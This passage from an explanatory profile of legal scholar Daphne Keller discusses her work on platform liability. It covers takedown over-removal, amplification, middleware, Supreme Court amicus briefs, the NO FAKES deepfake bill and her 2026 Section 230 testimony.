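Keller's arguments about takedown procedures and filters depend on how often platforms make mistakes. Her 2020 chapter with Paddy Leerssen, *Facts and Where to Find Them*, reviewed what people outside the companies could find out. It draws on copyright studies that had documented plenty of over-removal, and adds some detail about how it happens. Google received more than 108 million removal requests for web search in six months, many generated by software. One, sent on behalf of the musician Usher, mistakenly targeted a film of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*. Smaller companies typically had no more than three people reading complaints.

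In 2011, Rishabh Dara sent Indian companies a range of unfounded complaints about issues other than copyright, and the companies usually complied. He got a news site to delete readers' comments about a proposed change to the gambling laws by citing a law against promoting gambling.

Keller and Leerssen also inferred from the rarity of counter-notices that many wrongful removals go unchallenged. Members of the Motion Picture Association of America had reported more than 25 million web addresses and received eight counter-notices. These figures support the inference less than most would, because a studio reporting copies of its own films is probably right nearly every time.

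The companies' own transparency reports gave totals for requests and removals but not the posts themselves, so nobody could check whether a decision was correct. The European Commission reported "important progress" when platforms' compliance with complaints under the hate speech code rose from 28 to 59 percent, but the increase could equally mean that complainants had learned to predict what platforms would remove. In the second half of 2018, YouTube counted more than 250,000 items reported under Germany's law on illegal online content, while Facebook counted 1,048, probably because its complaint form was harder to find.

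The best source was Lumen, a Harvard archive of takedown requests that companies choose to share. It keeps the documents, which let the law professor Eugene Volokh discover that many people had sent Google forged court orders. But most of its material came from Google.

The chapter ends with a long list of things nobody knew. Among them were how accurate filters are for different languages and kinds of content, whether human review corrects their errors, and what it costs other people when platforms remove too little. Access to some of the data has since become worse. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on its services, and X has restricted access to its data and raised the price, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship?*

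## What has she done at Stanford since 2020?

In 2020 Keller left the Center for Internet and Society to start the Program on Platform Regulation at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The program was meant to analyze proposed platform laws for lawmakers, academics and civil society groups, and to predict how they would affect users' rights and competition. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Announcing the New Program on Platform Regulation* lists the Knight, Charles Koch and Hewlett foundations and Microsoft as funders of her work. Microsoft runs a search engine, so it had a direct interest in the subject. The Koch grant was for research, public education, a research fellow and graduate students, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *New Stanford program will explore implications of making companies responsible* (2020).

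She was still at the Cyber Policy Center in December 2024, when *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) listed her as a contributor. By March 18, 2026, she had her present job in the law school's Program in Law, Science and Technology, and Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) gives that title. Some biographies still give her old title.

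### Teaching

Keller is a lecturer in law and a research scholar. She regularly teaches "Foundations of Internet Speech Platform Regulation", which Stanford Law School lists for law and international policy students in the winters of 2025 and 2026. She has also taught "Governance of the Internet" and "Free Speech, Democracy and the Internet".

Keller put the syllabus for her fall 2020 class, Platform Regulation, online for other teachers to reuse. It covers 18 sessions. After two introductory classes, students read research on how platforms handle complaints in practice and the U.S. Copyright Office's account of rights owners who say the takedown system fails them. They then studied copyright, Section 230, federal criminal law, the First Amendment, and Brazilian and European law. One session covered companies that most users never think about, such as the network provider Cloudflare, which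 had cut off the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer.

The class twice read *Zhang v. Baidu*, the case of the Chinese democracy activists. Keller made the Google Spain ruling optional because assigning it "never went all that well." She also told students she didn't like assigning her own work and asked them to suggest substitutes.

### Amplification

Many proposals at the time rested on the idea that platforms aren't responsible for what users say but should be responsible for what the platforms amplify by ranking or recommending it. Keller responded to this idea in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, a 2021 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, she noted that her policy preferences had led her to work at Google and that the job had presumably shaped them.

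Keller argues that if Congress let the town forum host the bribery post but made it liable for putting the post at the top of the page, the law would face the same First Amendment test as an order to delete the post. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cable operators to limit access to sexual programming but did not ban it. The Court said that content-based burdens on speech get the same strict scrutiny as content-based bans. A federal appeals court later applied the principle to websites, ruling that election officials could not restrict a page's title more tightly than its text, since the text is useless if nobody reaches it.

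The forum's owner would also have the same incentive as before to play safe, and would bury the post because they couldn't find out whether the councillor took the bribe. The author might not notice, because a demoted post stays up. Keller concludes that the law should make platforms delete illegal speech if they can reliably identify it. If they can't, she argues, a law about ranking will suppress lawful speech too.

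That leaves out doubtful posts whose harm grows with their audience. A legislature could reasonably accept more mistakes in recommendations than in deletions, because a wrongly demoted post stays online. Keller concedes that other countries' courts might accept this reasoning, but she objects that American precedent doesn't support it. Her argument is therefore stronger as constitutional law than as policy.

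Another problem with laws against amplifying lawful but awful speech is that someone has to define it. The right to be forgotten poses the same problem because it covers information that is legal to publish but not to show in a search for someone's name. Keller writes that she helped make such decisions at Google, including how many years must pass before a convicted drunk driver could hide the conviction, and whether it mattered that he now drove for a living. Google fought many requests before regulators and courts, which produced some public case law. She doubts that social media companies would spend the money to do the same.

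American law has a precedent for restricting speech in only one medium. In *FCC v. Pacifica* (1978), the Supreme Court let the government penalize a radio station for a profane comedy routine that was legal in a club. But in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it refused to extend its broadcasting rules to the internet. Keller admits that part of *Reno* is outdated. The Court thought people rarely came across indecent material online by accident, which is hard to say of people using a recommendation feed.

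She was more open to rules that apply regardless of what a post says, but found problems with them too. Showing posts in chronological order would reward people who post constantly, and would stop platforms from demoting material that barely complies with their rules. A "circuit breaker," which caps how fast any post can spread, would most affect breaking news, such as the video of George Floyd's death. She preferred competition among ranking services and privacy laws that let people control how a platform uses their data to rank posts.

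### Middleware

The competition she had in mind would come from middleware, independent services that let users choose who filters or ranks what they see on a platform. Users could stay on Facebook with their friends but have a church, a newspaper or a fact-checking group arrange their feeds. She called the idea "a path forward in a neighborhood full of dead ends" in Keller (2021), *The Future of Platform Power*, part of an exchange with her Stanford colleague Francis Fukuyama. Middleware avoids the main constitutional objection to other proposals because the government would not choose anyone's speech rules.

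She then listed four unsolved problems. Two were outside her expertise: whether newcomers could process a large platform's data well enough, and how anyone would get paid. The third was the cost of moderation. Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators, which no small provider could match. Providers could share a database of basic facts, so that only one of them paid to translate a viral Brazilian song. But the database might also spread the big platforms' judgments, which would defeat the purpose. An earlier project, the Internet Content Rating Association, had counted on outside groups to compile lists of websites to block or allow, but none did. The association had offered them no way to make money.

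Privacy is the hardest of the four. A user can give a middleware company her own data, but her feed consists largely of her friends' posts. Keller's example is a cousin who shares breastfeeding photographs with a few friends and also comments on a private post that COVID-19 vaccines are a hoax. Fukuyama would not let the middleware company see such posts. This would protect the cousin's privacy, but the company could not respond to the vaccine claim. Keller estimated that on Facebook the company might then miss content from more than 80 percent of users. Letting it see friends' posts would repeat what happened in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when an outside app collected data on its users' friends. Keller had seen no convincing technical solution.

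Other critics thought that middleware, even if it worked, would not stem toxic content and might make it worse. The closing essay of the exchange, also titled *The Future of Platform Power*, attributes this view to Robert Faris, Joan Donovan, Nathalie Maréchal and others. Fukuyama replied that neither governments nor companies could legitimately use their power to suppress that content. Keller concedes that more choice will not help anyone who worries about what other people choose.

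Bluesky, a social network that began as a Twitter project, now lets users pick feeds and moderation services run by outsiders, which partly answers the technical question. But Bluesky was built around public posts, so it has mostly avoided the problem of the cousin's private posts.

### Two Supreme Court briefs

Both arguments soon reached the Supreme Court. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, sued over YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. They argued that Section 230 protects hosting a video but not recommending it. Keller and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Google in an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. They argued that a platform cannot publish huge amounts of material without choosing what to show, and that liability for those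 choices would lead it to suppress lawful speech.

The Court sent the Gonzalez family's case back without ruling on Section 230, because their claims were much the same as those it rejected in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In *Taamneh*, the Court held unanimously that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by hosting and recommending Islamic State content through systems that treated all content alike.

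*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned must-carry rules. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had limited their ability to ban political candidates. Keller worked with the law professor Jack Balkin and a Yale clinic on a brief for Fukuyama, who shares the states' concern about the platforms' power. The brief opposed the laws and offered middleware as a way to reduce that power without giving the state control over speech.

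The Court set aside the appeals courts' rulings on both laws and sent the cases back, because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform compiling a feed makes expressive choices that the First Amendment protects, and that Texas could not override those choices to get a better balance of views. This was close to what Keller had argued since 2019, although the Court did not adopt middleware as the alternative.

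### The NO FAKES bill

In August 2025 Keller published a working paper, *The NO FAKES Bill: A Terrible Speech Law for Our Times*. The bill would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and likeness, which they could license and their heirs could inherit. The 2026 version, available on GovInfo, defines a replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" of an identifiable person. Sharing one without permission would be illegal unless an exception applied, such as those for news, satire and parody. Offering a tool designed mainly to produce unauthorized replicas would also be illegal. Because the new right counts as intellectual property, Section 230 would not protect platforms from claims under the bill.

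Techdirt's *Amy Klobuchar Wants To Break The Internet* quotes Keller's objections to the bill at length. She finds its exceptions hard to parse, and thinks that with very high damages for mistakes, journalists and artists would avoid even uses the bill allows. Agents could demand license fees on behalf of the living and the dead. Platforms would have to remove material when someone complained, and many would then have to filter out further copies, including copies in lawful new contexts. She also expects people to complain about genuine footage that they wish were fake.

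The sponsors focus on the victims. Senator Chris Coons said that nobody, "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader," should have to worry about such theft, as Tuccille reported in *Reason*. Senator Marsha Blackburn spoke of scammers and online predators, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Someone altered footage of Senator Amy Klobuchar at a hearing so that she seemed to make a vulgar complaint about a jeans advertisement. The clip drew more than a million views on X, and she wanted it removed or labeled.

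Techdirt calls the Klobuchar video obvious satire, which the bill's own exception would protect. If that is right, Klobuchar's example supports Keller, because it suggests that people depicted in fakes will read the exceptions narrowly. But Techdirt also reports that the newscaster Chris Cuomo mistook a very similar fake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a real video. The sponsors have a stronger case when a scammer has copied a private person's voice. Keller mainly objects to how much else the bill would cover.

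Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) pointed out that the 2025 version let users answer a complaint only by going to court. The version introduced in Congress in May 2026 adds a counter-notice. Suppose someone anonymously posts a video of the councillor accepting an envelope, and she tells the forum that AI made it. According to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the poster could swear under penalty of perjury that the video is real. The counter-notice must include a notarized signature, an address, a telephone number and consent to be sued in federal court. To restore the video, the forum must send the councillor a copy of the counter-notice and then wait at least 14 days. If she sues in that time, the video stays down. Each knowingly false counter-notice costs at least $25,000.

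This does little to meet Keller's objections. An employee who filmed the councillor at work would have to reveal his identity to her. The forum may restore the video but does not have to, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in a July 2026 critique. Leaving an unlawful replica up could cost a platform $25,000 per work if it acted in good faith and as much as $750,000 if it did not, so most platforms would have little reason to risk it. Cato adds that a complainant could get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous user, without a judge reviewing the claim.

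The filtering duty also remains. The bill describes matching technology precise enough that it is "effectively certain" not to confuse one piece of material with another. That should prevent many false matches, but Keller is concerned about correct ones, because a news report about a fake video may contain the video itself.

McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. A few senators had First Amendment concerns that they expected to resolve before the full Senate voted, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Siler (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* that in mid-July the bill was still waiting for that vote.

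### Section 230 and platform design

Keller testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, just after Section 230 turned 30. Adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, she called the law flawed but better than the alternatives. She cited the bankruptcy of the video site Veoh to argue that the law matters most to small companies. A typical early startup spends about $55,000 a month in total, so even a lawsuit it would win could put it out of business. She told the senators that when large platforms endorse changes to the law, they are signaling that they can live with the consequences.

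Veoh illustrates the cost of litigation well, but it was a copyright case. In her 2020 syllabus, Keller explains that copyright matters so much to platforms and their investors "because copyright damages are so massive." A defamation suit over one post is usually a smaller threat, although a small company could face many of them.

She also defended Section 230 as protection against jawboning. Threats from Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had temporarily driven the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air. When CBS declined to broadcast Stephen Colbert's interview with the Senate candidate James Talarico, people could still watch it on YouTube. Section 230 is part of the reason for the difference, but the bigger reason is probably that broadcasters need licenses from Carr's agency and YouTube doesn't. Roll Call quotes her saying more broadly at the hearing that speech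 is vulnerable to this pressure because it depends on a few big companies.

Much of the current fight is over "design," a word that lawmakers and plaintiffs use for very different things. Keller did not object to privacy disclosures, accurate labels for users' options, or limits on data collection. She thought middleware requirements were promising, but that platforms would challenge aggressive ones under the First Amendment. She considered a law suspect if it regulated design in name but made platforms change their speech rules in practice. Her example was California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, parts of which the Ninth Circuit had blocked because they turned companies into "censors for the State." She put laws on amplification in the same group.

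Autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications fell in between. Courts were still deciding whether Section 230 or the First Amendment covers these features, and whether the features break any law when considered apart from the content they deliver. She asked Congress to wait. Yet in the same testimony she had warned that lawsuits without Section 230 would not produce clear rules, because state laws and platforms differ. Lawsuits over endless scrolling would probably have the same problem.

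Courts had already accepted one kind of design claim. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

The best reply to Keller's position on recommendations is the Third Circuit's decision in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which uses *Moody*. A mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the girl. Section 230 protects platforms only for information that someone else provided. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, its recommendations are the platform's own speech and the statute does not cover them. On this view, a platform cannot claim both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity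 for its feed.

This reasoning is weak because every publisher makes expressive choices, as Prodigy did when it deleted posts, and Congress passed Section 230 to protect companies that make them. Other appeals courts have held that the statute does cover recommendations. But the Third Circuit's reading makes it harder to argue for the platforms in both *Gonzalez* and *Moody*, as Keller did.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed lawsuits to continue, many of them from families and school districts who say social media companies designed their products to hook children. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers autoplay or endless scrolling.
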